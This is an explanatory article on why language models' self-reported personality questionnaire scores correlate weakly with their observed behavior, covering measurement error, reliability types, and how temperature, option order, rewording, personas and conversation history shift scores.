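# How unreliable questionnaire scores limit the correlation between language models' self-reported traits and their behavior

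## Trait scores, behavior scores and measurement error

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. For several years, researchers have given these models personality and values questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The model rates statements about itself, and the researcher turns the ratings into scores and treats them as measures of tendencies such as orderliness, caution or warmth. Much of the appeal of questionnaires is that they are cheaper to run than observing what a model does over many realistic tasks.

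In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about typical chatbot habits and had people rate the same models' replies to everyday requests. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the ratings was .09, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This low correlation has at least two possible explanations. The models' self-descriptions may have little to do with their behavior, or the two may be related, but the scores too unreliable to show it. A questionnaire score can change when someone rewords a question or reorders the answers, and such changes push the correlation toward zero. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some measurement theory and an understanding of what goes into the scores.

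### From answers to a trait score

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which divides human personality into extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A common Big Five questionnaire is the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44 short statements and a five-point answer scale. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models the BFI and a longer test of 300 items. Their prompt (the text a model receives) for each BFI item has a lead-in such as "Thinking about the statement", then the item, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", then a request to rate agreement from 1 to 5. Every number is labeled, from 1 for "disagree strongly" through 3 for "neither agree nor disagree" to 5 for "agree strongly". One of their printed examples uses the letters A to E instead of numbers.

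Researchers record a model's answer to a questionnaire item in different ways. Serapio-García and colleagues took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so chance played no part in the choice. Contreras had each model write its answer to each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and averaged the results. The temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, was 1.0. For the seven of the 25 models whose probabilities were available, the 30-run averages correlated almost perfectly (.999) with averages computed directly from the probabilities.

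Some items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them lowers the trait score. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) lists the four items for Organization, one part of conscientiousness, from the BFI-2, a later version of the inventory. The answers in this table are invented.

| "I am someone who..." | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to be disorganized | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Is systematic, likes to keep things in order | forward | 4 | 4 |
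| Keeps things neat and tidy | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up | reverse | 1 | 5 |

On a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6. The mean of the last column is 4.5, a high score for orderliness. The mean of the raw answers is 3.0, which would make the same model look only moderately orderly. A model's trait score is its score on one scale, usually the mean of its item answers after this step.

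Reverse-keyed items are meant to catch a respondent who agrees with everything. A model that answered 4 to four statements, two of them reverse-keyed, would score 4, 4, 2 and 2, which averages to the midpoint of 3. The cancellation is complete only when half the items are reverse-keyed, and only 16 of the BFI's 44 items are. Reversing the scores is also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras scored some items in the wrong direction. On guardedness, a scale for self-described caution and readiness to refuse, the faulty scores correlated −.42 with the correct ones, and fixing the mistake removed a positive link with behavior that the earlier version had reported.

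### From replies to a behavior score

A behavior score summarizes as a number what a model does, either in a task or in open-ended answers. To collect open-ended answers, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of casual users, asking, for example, how many litter boxes to buy for two cats or when the Roman Empire fell. Each of the 25 models answered every prompt five times, producing 2,500 replies. Then 151 people rated 300 of these replies by marking, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with five statements about each one. The statement for verbosity was "The AI provided more information than what was asked for" or, at random, a version with the opposite meaning. A model's behavior score for verbosity is the average of these ratings over its replies. The median model had 37 ratings per score.

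Contreras also measured verbosity by counting words, and the count correlated only .44 with the human ratings. Two sensible measures of what seems to be the same behavior can therefore rank the models rather differently, so a weak correlation with a questionnaire may result as much from the behavior score as from the trait score.

Other studies measure behavior with set tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with a card game about risk, a conformity test in the style of Solomon Asch's experiments (for sycophancy, the habit of giving way to others' opinions), a two-stage test of stated confidence (for honesty) and an association test for implicit bias. Each task yields a number that is used in the correlation in the same way as an average rating.

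### What the points in the correlation are

A trait–behavior correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely trait scores and behavior scores rise and fall together across a set of data points. Studies differ in what each point represents, and this choice, called the unit of analysis, changes what the correlation means.

Contreras's study compares 25 models, treating each as one data point. A positive correlation for verbosity would mean that models which describe themselves as wordier than other models also strike readers as wordier. Kocielnik and colleagues compute the correlation within each model instead. They run each model under about 54 conditions, varying the temperature, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of chance choices) and the system prompt (a standing instruction that an operator places ahead of the conversation). They collect a trait score and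 a behavior score in every condition, correlate the two across conditions, and then pool the results of the 11 models. A positive correlation here means that when a change of settings shifts a model's self-description, its behavior tends to shift the same way.

Serapio-García and colleagues also examined variation within individual models. They combined 50 short biographies for the model to adopt (one begins "I like to garden") with five lead-ins and five wordings of the answer scale, for 1,250 combinations. A model's scores must vary to correlate with anything, and the biographies were the main way of producing that variation.

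Suppose that a new system prompt raises a model's extraversion score from 3.2 to 3.9. A researcher comparing models under one standard prompt would count that change as error, because it could move the model past several others for a reason unrelated to how the models differ. But the change may be the variation of interest to a researcher studying one model across conditions, who wants to know whether the model also behaves in a more extraverted way under the new prompt. An estimate of measurement error from an across-model study therefore can't be reused in a within-model one. The correlations between self-reports and behavior can differ too. Across 25 models, those that rate themselves as wordier could also give wordier replies, even if no change of settings moves the two together in any single model.

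### True scores and random error

Classical test theory, which grew out of work that Charles Spearman published in 1904, starts from a simple equation:

observed score = true score + random error

The true score is the average that a respondent would get over an unlimited number of independent administrations of the test. Random error is whatever makes one administration differ from that average. The theory assumes that the errors average out to zero and have no correlation with the true scores. It follows that the variance of the observed scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

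reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between observed scores are all noise, to 1, where there is no noise. Here is the arithmetic for five invented models.

| Model | True score | Random error | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | +0.25 | 2.25 |
| B | 2.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 3.50 | +0.50 | 4.00 |
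| E | 4.00 | −0.25 | 3.75 |

The true scores have a variance of 0.50, the errors 0.125 and the observed scores 0.625, so the reliability is 0.50 / 0.625, or .80. That is respectable by the usual conventions of personality research, but A and B have still swapped ranks, and so have D and E.

If the errors stay the same but the models' true scores are closer together, at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, the true variance drops to 0.02 and the reliability to 0.02 / 0.145, or about .14. The questionnaire is as precise as before, but the differences between models are now small relative to its errors. Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the group that took it. An estimate from a varied pool of models may be far too high for a pool of closely related ones.

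In real data, researchers can't observe the true scores or the errors, so they estimate reliability by measuring more than once. If two administrations of a questionnaire share the same true scores and have independent errors of the same size, the expected correlation between them equals the reliability. In a large group of models with scores constructed like those of the five above, that correlation would be about .80.

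A true score can be inaccurate. If a model rates itself half a point too agreeable every time it takes the questionnaire, that half point is part of its true score, because it doesn't average out. An error that recurs like this is called systematic error, and a test can have a lot of it and still have a reliability close to 1.

### What counts as an administration

When a person retakes a personality test after a month, their mood and circumstances have changed, and they may remember some of their earlier answers. A model stays the same between fresh conversations and nothing carries over from the last one, so reruns of an identical prompt differ mostly because of the randomness that temperature controls. Contreras compared each model's first 15 runs with its last 15 and found correlations between .965 and .994 on the five scales, but warned against reading these figures like human retest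 correlations.

If a researcher puts all 44 items into one long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it uses to produce the next one, which works somewhat like memory. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately to rule this out.

A researcher also has to decide which administrations to treat as interchangeable, because the true score is an average over that set. If the set contains only reruns of one exact prompt, any increase in a model's score caused by the prompt's wording counts as part of the true score, but if the set also includes other reasonable wordings, the same increase counts as error.

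The common estimates of reliability correspond to different decisions of this sort. Rerun reliability is the agreement between scores from repeated runs of the same prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores from differently worded, ordered or formatted versions meant to measure the same trait. Internal consistency is how strongly the items on one scale correlate with each other, and researchers usually report it as the coefficient Cronbach's alpha. A questionnaire can do well on one of these estimates and badly on another, and some are more informative than others about how likely it is to predict behavior.

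Contreras's alphas also depend heavily on the unit of analysis. Across the 25 models, they lie between .930 and .974. Within a single model, with its 30 runs as the respondents, most alphas for the same items are near zero and many are negative. Reruns of a single model have no true differences among them, so their answers to different items have no reason to correlate.

### How well traits predict behavior in people

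A weak correlation between models' self-reported traits and their behavior is hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and argued that broad personality traits typically correlate with behavior in a particular situation at only about .20 to .30. Kocielnik and colleagues cite later meta-analyses in which the correlation rarely exceeds about .20. A correlation of .20 accounts for 4 percent of the variance in behavior, and one of .30 accounts for 9 percent.

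Narrower questions predict behavior better. The same paper gives a correlation of about .47 between people's stated intention to do a specific thing and their doing it. An item about intending to turn over cards carefully in this game matches the behavior much more closely than an item about being a cautious person.

So even a questionnaire with no random error, given to models that resembled people in this respect, might correlate with a single behavior at no more than .20 or .30. Contreras's correlation of .09 is only loosely comparable, because that questionnaire covered specific chatbot habits and the behavior scores averaged ratings of several replies per model. Both choices should raise the expected correlation above the figure for a broad trait and a single act. The 95 percent confidence interval for Contreras's correlation runs from −.07 to .18, just below the lower human figure of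 .20.

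## How paraphrase, option order, temperature and framing change a model's scores

A model's trait score depends partly on choices the researcher makes: the temperature, the order of the answer options, the wording of the items, and any instructions or conversation that precede them. Some make scores scatter, while others consistently shift them in one direction. Published effect sizes are easy to misread because some describe single answers and others describe trait scores, which average many answers.

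### Temperature

A language model computes a number, the logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

In this formula z(i) is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between the probabilities and a high one narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit.

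Suppose a model at temperature T = 1 answers "4" to an item with probability .6 and "5" with probability .4. Its expected score is .6 × 4 + .4 × 5 = 4.4. The variance of one answer is .6 × (4 − 4.4)² + .4 × (5 − 4.4)² = .24, so the standard deviation (SD) is √.24 ≈ .49. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become .69 and .31, and the expected score drops to 4.31. At T = 0 the model always answers "4".

The answer at T = 0 is repeatable but not necessarily accurate. It is 0.4 points below the average answer at T = 1 and doesn't show that "5" was nearly as likely. More runs at T = 0 would give the same answer, so they can't average out the gap. Contreras's method, which averages 30 runs at temperature 1.0, would score this item at about 4.4, while Serapio-García and colleagues' method, which takes the most likely option, would score it at 4. Over a whole scale, such gaps may partly cancel because the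 most likely answer is above the average for some items and below it for others, but this isn't guaranteed.

Near-ties also make answers at T = 0 sensitive to small changes in wording. If a slight rewording changes the probabilities of "4" and "5" from .6 and .4 to .48 and .52, the expected score rises by only .12, but the answer at T = 0 jumps a whole point, from 4 to 5. The same rewording would not change the answer to an item on which "4" has a probability of .95. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore removes the noise between runs but allows larger jumps when the prompt changes.

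A model's answers can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave the same 120-item Big Five questionnaire three times at this setting to seven models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Three of the models gave the same answers every time, but GPT-4-Turbo did so on only 84 percent of the items.

They then varied five things one at a time, with three variants of each, and counted the items that got the same score under all three. They ran this test once with each item in a fresh conversation and once with the earlier questions and answers left in place. The table gives these counts as percentages of all items, with medians calculated from the published results for the seven models.

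| What varied | Lowest model | Median | Highest model | Median with earlier answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three reruns) | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5) | 40 | 71 | 90 | 72 |
| Wording of the items | 28 | 54 | 72 | 65 |
| Wording of the options | 12 | 49 | 69 | 70 |
| Instructions | 13 | 39 | 53 | 33 |
| Order of the options | 8 | 33 | 54 | 43 |

This is a strict count, since a change from 4 to 5 on one of three runs matters as much as a change from 1 to 5. Two answers to the same item at different temperatures differed by an average of .08 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by .76 points for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. For most of the seven models, temperature was the least disruptive of the five changes.

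### Option order

A model's choice from a list can depend on each option's position and on its letter or number label. Reversing the list usually changes both at once, because "A" or "1" now labels the opposite answer.

If a model's answers drift 0.3 points toward the end of the list of options, its measured agreement is 0.3 too high when "agree strongly" comes last and 0.3 too low when it comes first. The scores from the two orders differ by 0.6, twice the bias, and averaging them removes the bias. Using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items also cancels the drift, just as it cancels a habit of agreeing.

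*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports this kind of drift in Phi-3-mini, a small model that answered survey questions on behalf of various demographic groups. Its average answers differed between the two option orders by about .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or .8 of a point on a five-point scale. In every group, the answers shifted toward options later in the list.

Tests on other models from 2023 and 2024 also found large order effects. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) reversed the options of the BFI, which changed an average of 62 percent of answers across eight models, seven of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) They also wrote a replacement test, TRAIT, with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about specific situations, such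 as whether to keep inviting friends along on a walk. Changing the option order altered 33.5 percent of answers to its Big Five questions. Some of the improvement may come from TRAIT offering four options instead of five, which makes two answers more likely to agree by chance.

Reversing a scale can also show that a model's answers don't reflect what the numbers mean. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave a 300-item Big Five test to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models. One of their prompts defined 1 as "agree" and 5 as "disagree", and a reversed version swapped them. After the answers were converted to the same direction, ChatGPT's openness score was 2.57 under the first definition and 3.60 under the second.

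Those two scores add up to about 6, and the pairs for the other four traits add up to between 5.90 and 6.07. A model that wrote the same numbers under both definitions would produce this pattern, because a written 4 counts as 4 in one direction and as 2 in the other. These averages can't prove that ChatGPT did this on every item, but they make it hard to treat either score as a measure of openness.

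Newer models may be less sensitive to option order. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, covers models such as Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing the options raised the average score by .03 on a scale from −1 to +1 (interval −.06 to .13, which includes zero), equivalent to .06 of a point on a five-point scale. This average rules out a large shift common to all the models, but individual models could still have shifted substantially in opposite directions.

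### Rewording and negation

A paraphrase tests whether a score depends on the exact words of an item. Sandhan and colleagues turned "Worry about things" into "Have anxiety about situations" and "Stress over issues". These mean roughly the same, but anxiety is a stronger word than worry, so a careful person might also rate the versions differently. Some of the change after a paraphrase is therefore a sensible response to a slightly different question. Paraphrasing also tends to change fewer answers than reordering the options. Lee and colleagues found that 22.9 percent of BFI answers changed after a paraphrase, about a third of the percentage that changed after the options were reordered.

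Questionnaires may be more sensitive to wording than other measures. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' stated values with their choices, using prompts that five models had each rewritten. The standard deviation across the rewritten versions was 9.3 percent of the mean on a 40-item values questionnaire and 2.5 percent for decisions in concrete scenarios. This comparison is loose, because the percentages depend on where each scale has its zero. The study also gave ten models the questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's profile of values was nearly the same in both, with correlations of at least .954. Rewording can therefore change the level of a score, even though the relative standing of a model's values stays nearly the same in translation.

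*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared self-report scores with other measures, including one computed from a model's internal activations, and found that self-report scores were the most sensitive to the prompt. Rewriting the questions changed these scores more than changing a line that set up a role-play did.

Turning an item into its opposite is a harder test than paraphrasing it, because a consistent model must change its answer. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, compiled 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires and wrote two opposites for each, one using a word such as "not" and one reversing the meaning without such a word. In 10 of the 15 models compared, the answer flipped about as often as expected by chance, or less.

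Most of the same models gave the same answer on more than 70 percent of questions when the researchers swapped "Yes" and "No" in the instructions. But a model that says yes to everything gets a perfect score on that check and zero on the negation check. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 60 percent on all four checks.

One possible reason for the failures is that models misread negative words. Another is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separates the two in 56 models. It scores each questionnaire twice, from the forward-keyed items alone and from the reverse-keyed items alone. If t is the trait and b the bias toward agreement, the scores are

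forward score = t + b

reverse score = t − b

and the gap between them is 2b. An unbiased respondent would get the same profile from both sets of items, but the models' profiles diverged, in large models as well as small ones.

Misread negatives can't explain much of this. On a 300-item Big Five test, leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse scores by no more than .08. This supports what Shu and colleagues found in older models, but the paper attributes the models' apparent consistency to response bias rather than to trouble with negation.

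The BFI's reverse-keyed items remove only part of this bias. Across the whole inventory, 28 items are forward-keyed and 16 are reverse-keyed, so (28 − 16) / 44, or 27 percent, of the bias remains.

### Instructions and personas

In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared three prompts from other researchers' published studies. The first listed the answers with letters, the second listed them with numbers, and the third only told the model to reply from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's openness score was 4.48 with the first, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third. Its neuroticism score fell from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52, and its scores on the other three traits fell as well.

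The prompts more likely changed how the model used the answer scale than which personality it expressed, because there would be little reason for extraversion and neuroticism to drop together if the personality had changed. Gupta and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons between prompts for each model. Of these, 29 were significant for ChatGPT and 19 to 26 for the Llama 2 models. The prompts differ in their labels, their phrasing and whether the item comes before or after the options, so the experiment can't show which difference affected the scores.

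Much smaller changes of format can matter too. In Shu and colleagues' tests, the share of valid answers from Falcon-7B, a small open model, fell from 100 percent to zero when the prompt had one extra space after its final colon. Consistency depended more on a model's family than on its size. The Flan-T5 models, which are small, changed at most 2 percent of their answers when the spacing changed, while GPT-4 changed about 12 percent when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon.

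Personality items have no correct answers, so researchers can't choose the prompt that produces the most correct answers, as they can for a mathematics test. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression* (2026), a study of 22 models, tried several prompts and kept the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. That rule is sensible in practice, but it doesn't bring the scores closer to those that other reasonable prompts would give.

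More recent evidence on instructions is mixed. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning and answer options. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little. Other models' scores changed more, and for some of them the size of the change differed by language. The two prompts were run in different periods, so unannounced updates to the models may explain some of the change.

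Updating a model doesn't always change its scores. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the BFI every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found no significant change, even though OpenAI replaced the model with a newer version during that time.

Personas have much larger effects, as they should. When Huang and colleagues assigned GPT-3.5-Turbo the personality of a reserved person with little energy, its extraversion score fell from 3.89 to 2.19. Less explicit context had a smaller effect. The model scored 2.45 on neuroticism after writing a short story meant to evoke anxiety, compared with 2.00 after a story about calm. In the *AuAu* tests, an authoritarian system prompt made most models switch from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them. As with any change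 of system prompt, whether such shifts count as error depends on the unit of analysis.

Giving a model a persona can make its answers less consistent. Every persona Shu and colleagues tried lowered negation consistency on average, even the bare instruction "You are a normal person".

### Earlier answers in the conversation

When a questionnaire runs as one long conversation, the earlier questions and answers work as examples of how to respond. In most of Sandhan and colleagues' comparisons, keeping this history made answers more uniform. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score under all three option orders on 45 percent of items without the history and on 91 percent with it.

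That uniformity arises partly because the models copy their own earlier answers. They normally chose the neutral option, C, on only two or three of the 120 items. In another experiment, the researchers replaced all of a model's earlier answers with C. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

Keeping the conversation history also changed the scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. The questionnaire gave a fairly repeatable profile both with and without the history, but the two profiles differed. High agreement among answers in one format is therefore no evidence that another format would give the same score.

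The order of the questions can also affect scores when earlier answers stay in the prompt. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. For their project, PERSIST, they collected over 2 million responses to the BFI, a 27-item test of three antisocial traits, and their own adaptations of both for chatbots. According to the abstract, the sample was 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The experiments on question order and wording covered 23 models, and a separate experiment on reasoning added others.

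In the main experiment, they asked the questions one at a time in 250 random orders, at temperature 0 and with the conversation history kept, so any change in an answer came mainly from the earlier conversation. Without the history, shuffling would have had no effect, because the prompt for each item would have been the same in every order. In a further experiment, they used 100 paraphrases of every item.

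Reordering the questions alone shifted some scores substantially, though larger models varied less. Keeping the conversation history made answers less variable in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters and more variable in the 19 smaller ones. Sandhan and colleagues' results with different temperatures fit this pattern. Keeping the history lowered agreement from 40 to 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and raised it from 46 to 58 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. Imitation may explain the difference, because a model that closely copies its earlier answers will also repeat an early chance deviation in later items.

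Two other tests found less of an order effect. Huang and colleagues saw no significant difference between three ways of ordering the BFI items, but they tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo and gave it the items in batches. In *CAPE*, question order also barely affected GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo, but it clearly changed the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when all items on one trait were grouped together. Huang and colleagues' null result therefore seems to hold for GPT-3.5-Turbo but not for models in general.

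Tosato and colleagues also tried several things that might have steadied the answers:

- **Adapted items.** Rewriting "Is depressed, blue" as "Focuses on negative aspects", and other human-centered items in the same way, made no significant difference to variability.
- **Personas.** A Buddhist monk persona and a teacher persona reduced variability, and a persona based on schizophrenia increased it. The abstract attributes higher variability to "misaligned personas" in general, but the increase for the antisocial persona was not significant.
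- **Reasoning.** Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering usually increased variability. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at 0.

In several model families, answers varied more from run to run when the model reasoned first, even though the probability of the chosen answer went up. Each run produced a different argument, and the answer then followed from that argument with high probability. For such a model, the answer probabilities from a single run describe only one line of reasoning, so a researcher who wants the average answer has to run both the reasoning and the answer repeatedly.

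### From single answers to trait scores

The best-known figure from PERSIST is that even models with more than 400 billion parameters have standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. This appears to be the spread of answers to single questions rather than of a trait score, since PERSIST defines its standard deviations over single questions.

A trait score usually varies less than the individual answers it averages. BFI extraversion has eight items. If each answer varies independently with an SD of .3, the SD of their mean is .3 / √8, or about .11. If all eight answers move together, it stays at .3. When the conversation history stays in the prompt, each answer influences the next, so full independence is unlikely and the true SD is probably between .11 and .3.

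PERSIST also tested few very large models. The question-order experiment included only one model above 400 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B. The DeepSeek models, which are larger, were included only in the reasoning experiment, which used a higher temperature. PERSIST is strong evidence that instability doesn't disappear with size, but weak evidence about how much remains in the largest models.

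Huang and colleagues measured how much whole trait scores varied across 2,500 settings, which were all the combinations of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. They gave each model the BFI once in every setting at temperature 0.

| Model | Mean openness | SD of openness across settings | Range of SDs over the five traits |
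|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.31 | .44 | .38 to .44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.15 | .53 | .46 to .53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.94 | .75 | .65 to .78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.77 | .87 | .72 to .87 |

Huang and colleagues drew a more favorable conclusion than the other early studies. They judged GPT-3.5-Turbo's reliability satisfactory, noting that its scores varied less than those of a large human sample, whose SDs run from .7 to .9. Single changes mostly had small average effects, and only 7 of 135 comparisons between one variant and the rest showed a difference above .15. The largest differences came from rewording the items, with one version raising extraversion by .26 and another lowering it by .29.

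Later work found more instability in other models, but it doesn't contradict these averages. Item wording accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in GPT-3.5-Turbo's extraversion scores, by a rough calculation from the published effects. The rest comes from the other changes, from combinations of changes and from the random batches in which the items appeared. For example, nearly all of the most deviant scores came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that also used numbers in descending order, so a study that varies one condition at a time can miss such failures.

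The comparison with people is harder to defend. The human SD measures differences between people, while the SDs in the table measure how much one model's score changes with the setting. Reliability depends on how large these changes are relative to the differences between models, which are small here. The four openness means have an SD of about .2, less than half of even GPT-3.5-Turbo's SD across settings. A change of setting can therefore move one model's score further than the typical distance between models, though it distorts a comparison less if it moves all the models' scores similarly.

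## Which kind of reliability matters for predicting behavior

When every model answers the same questionnaire, a change of wording changes the correlation between trait scores and behavior only if it shifts some models' scores more than others. In an invented example, three models have behavior scores of 20, 30 and 40. Wording B raises every model's trait score by 0.5 compared with wording A, so the correlation stays the same. Wording C also raises the scores by 0.5 on average, but by different amounts for different models, so it can change the correlation.

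| Model | Behavior score | Trait score, wording A | Trait score, wording B | Trait score, wording C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| G | 30 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| H | 40 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correlation with behavior | | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 |

A correlation depends on each score's distance from the mean. Wording B shifts every score and the mean by the same amount, so the correlation doesn't change. Wording C raises F by a full point, H by half a point and G not at all, which puts F above G and lowers the correlation to .50. This uneven effect is called a model-by-wording interaction. A researcher who looked only at the average change would miss it, because the average change is the same for both rewordings.

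An even shift does act as error when models answer different wordings, as can happen when a researcher combines scores from several studies. If F answered wording B while G and H answered wording A, the correlation would be .87. The shift also acts as error in a within-model study that changes the wording between conditions, because it moves only some of the data points.

Real rewordings usually have both effects. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of structural novelty in what models write, compared models' scores under six wordings of a prompt. Across the 15 pairs of wordings, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, ranged from .58 to .97, with a median of .75. The average difference between a model's scores under two wordings ranged from 0.49 to 2.38 points. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others.

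Translation also affects questionnaire results unevenly. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. Some changes were common to many models, such as higher scores for loyalty and respect for authority in Chinese. But the size of the changes differed between models, and GPT-5.4's profile changed least. Kimi-K2 gave no usable answer to 34 percent of items in English and 6 percent in Chinese, while the two Claude models had rates near 3 percent. A model that skips items is scored on a smaller, different set of items than the other models, so a change of language can also alter the models' ranking by changing which items they skip.

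### What each estimate leaves free to vary

Rerun reliability, parallel-forms reliability and internal consistency each let something different vary, so they answer different questions.

| Estimate | What varies | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun reliability | Chance in the choice of words | The whole prompt | Would the same prompt order the models the same way again? |
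| Parallel-forms reliability | Wording, order or format | The intended trait | Would another reasonable version order the models the same way? |
| Internal consistency | The items within a scale | Instructions and answer options | Do the items of the scale order the models alike? |

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) ties the required evidence to the claim a researcher wants to make. Researchers who describe a model's stable tendencies need to report all three reliability estimates. Those who use a model only as a research tool, for example to sort texts into categories, need to report internal consistency only if the tool uses a scale of several items, and the other two only if it will be used repeatedly or on a large scale. A study that correlates trait scores with behavior makes a claim about stable tendencies, so by this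 standard it needs all three.

The three kinds of reliability aren't equally informative about behavior. Suppose a model rates itself half a point more cautious than other models do because of one phrase in the instructions. Rerun reliability counts the half point as part of the true score because every run includes the phrase. But the phrase is absent when a user asks the model how many litter boxes to buy, so there is little reason to expect the extra caution in the reply. For predicting behavior, the half point is error. Parallel-forms reliability is the most relevant of the three because it is the only one that varies the instructions and so counts the half point as error.

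Internal consistency partly reflects sensitivity to wording, because the items of a scale are all worded differently. If a model responds oddly to one item, Cronbach's alpha goes down. But a reaction to the instructions or the answer scale can affect every item in the same direction, which raises alpha.

The BFI's extraversion scale gives an extreme example in Contreras's data. The forward-keyed items alone had an alpha of .932 across the 25 models, which looks excellent. With the reverse-keyed items included, alpha was .167. The likely cause is acquiescence, which adds a bias b to the trait t in the forward-keyed scores and subtracts it in the reverse-keyed ones. When t and b are unrelated, the covariance between the two sets is

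covariance = variance of t − variance of b

If models differ about as much in how readily they agree with statements as in extraversion, the covariance between the two halves of the scale is close to zero, and the halves rank the models in unrelated ways. The forward-keyed items correlate with each other, but partly because they share the bias toward agreement.

The same doubt applies to two of Contreras's five new scales, boldness and verbosity, which have high alphas but few reverse-keyed items. The average gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is at most 0.22 points on the new scales, compared with 0.635 for BFI extraversion, so the problem is probably smaller on the new scales. Contreras also kept the 100 of 240 statements that grouped together most clearly, which favored high alphas. Recomputing alpha from the 15 runs not used to select items gave almost the same values,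 but those runs came from the same 25 models.

### Splitting the variance into parts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends classical test theory to several sources of error at once. In the simplest version for this problem, every model answers every wording several times, and each score is a sum:

score = overall mean + model + wording + model-by-wording + residual

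The model term is how far a model's average over all wordings lies from the overall mean. The wording term is the even shift that a wording causes in all models, and the model-by-wording term is the uneven remainder. The residual is what still varies between reruns of the same prompt. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

V(score) = V(model) + V(wording) + V(model × wording) + V(residual)

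Suppose a researcher gives all the models the same w wordings, runs each wording r times and averages the results. The reliability of the averages, for the purpose of comparing models, is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording) / w + V(residual) / (w × r)]

The denominator doesn't include V(wording) because a shift that is equal for every model doesn't affect the comparison between them. A researcher who wants to know whether a model scores above some fixed level, or who gives different wordings to different models, has to add V(wording) / w to the denominator.

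With invented variances of .25 for model, .09 for wording, .10 for model-by-wording and .05 for the residual, one wording and 30 runs give a reliability of .25 / (.25 + .10 + .0017), or .71. Rerun reliability for the same data is (.25 + .10) / (.25 + .10 + .0017), or .995, because it counts the model-by-wording variance as part of the true scores. Both figures are correct for what they measure. More runs would bring rerun reliability closer to 1 but could not raise the first figure above .25 / .35, which is also about .71.

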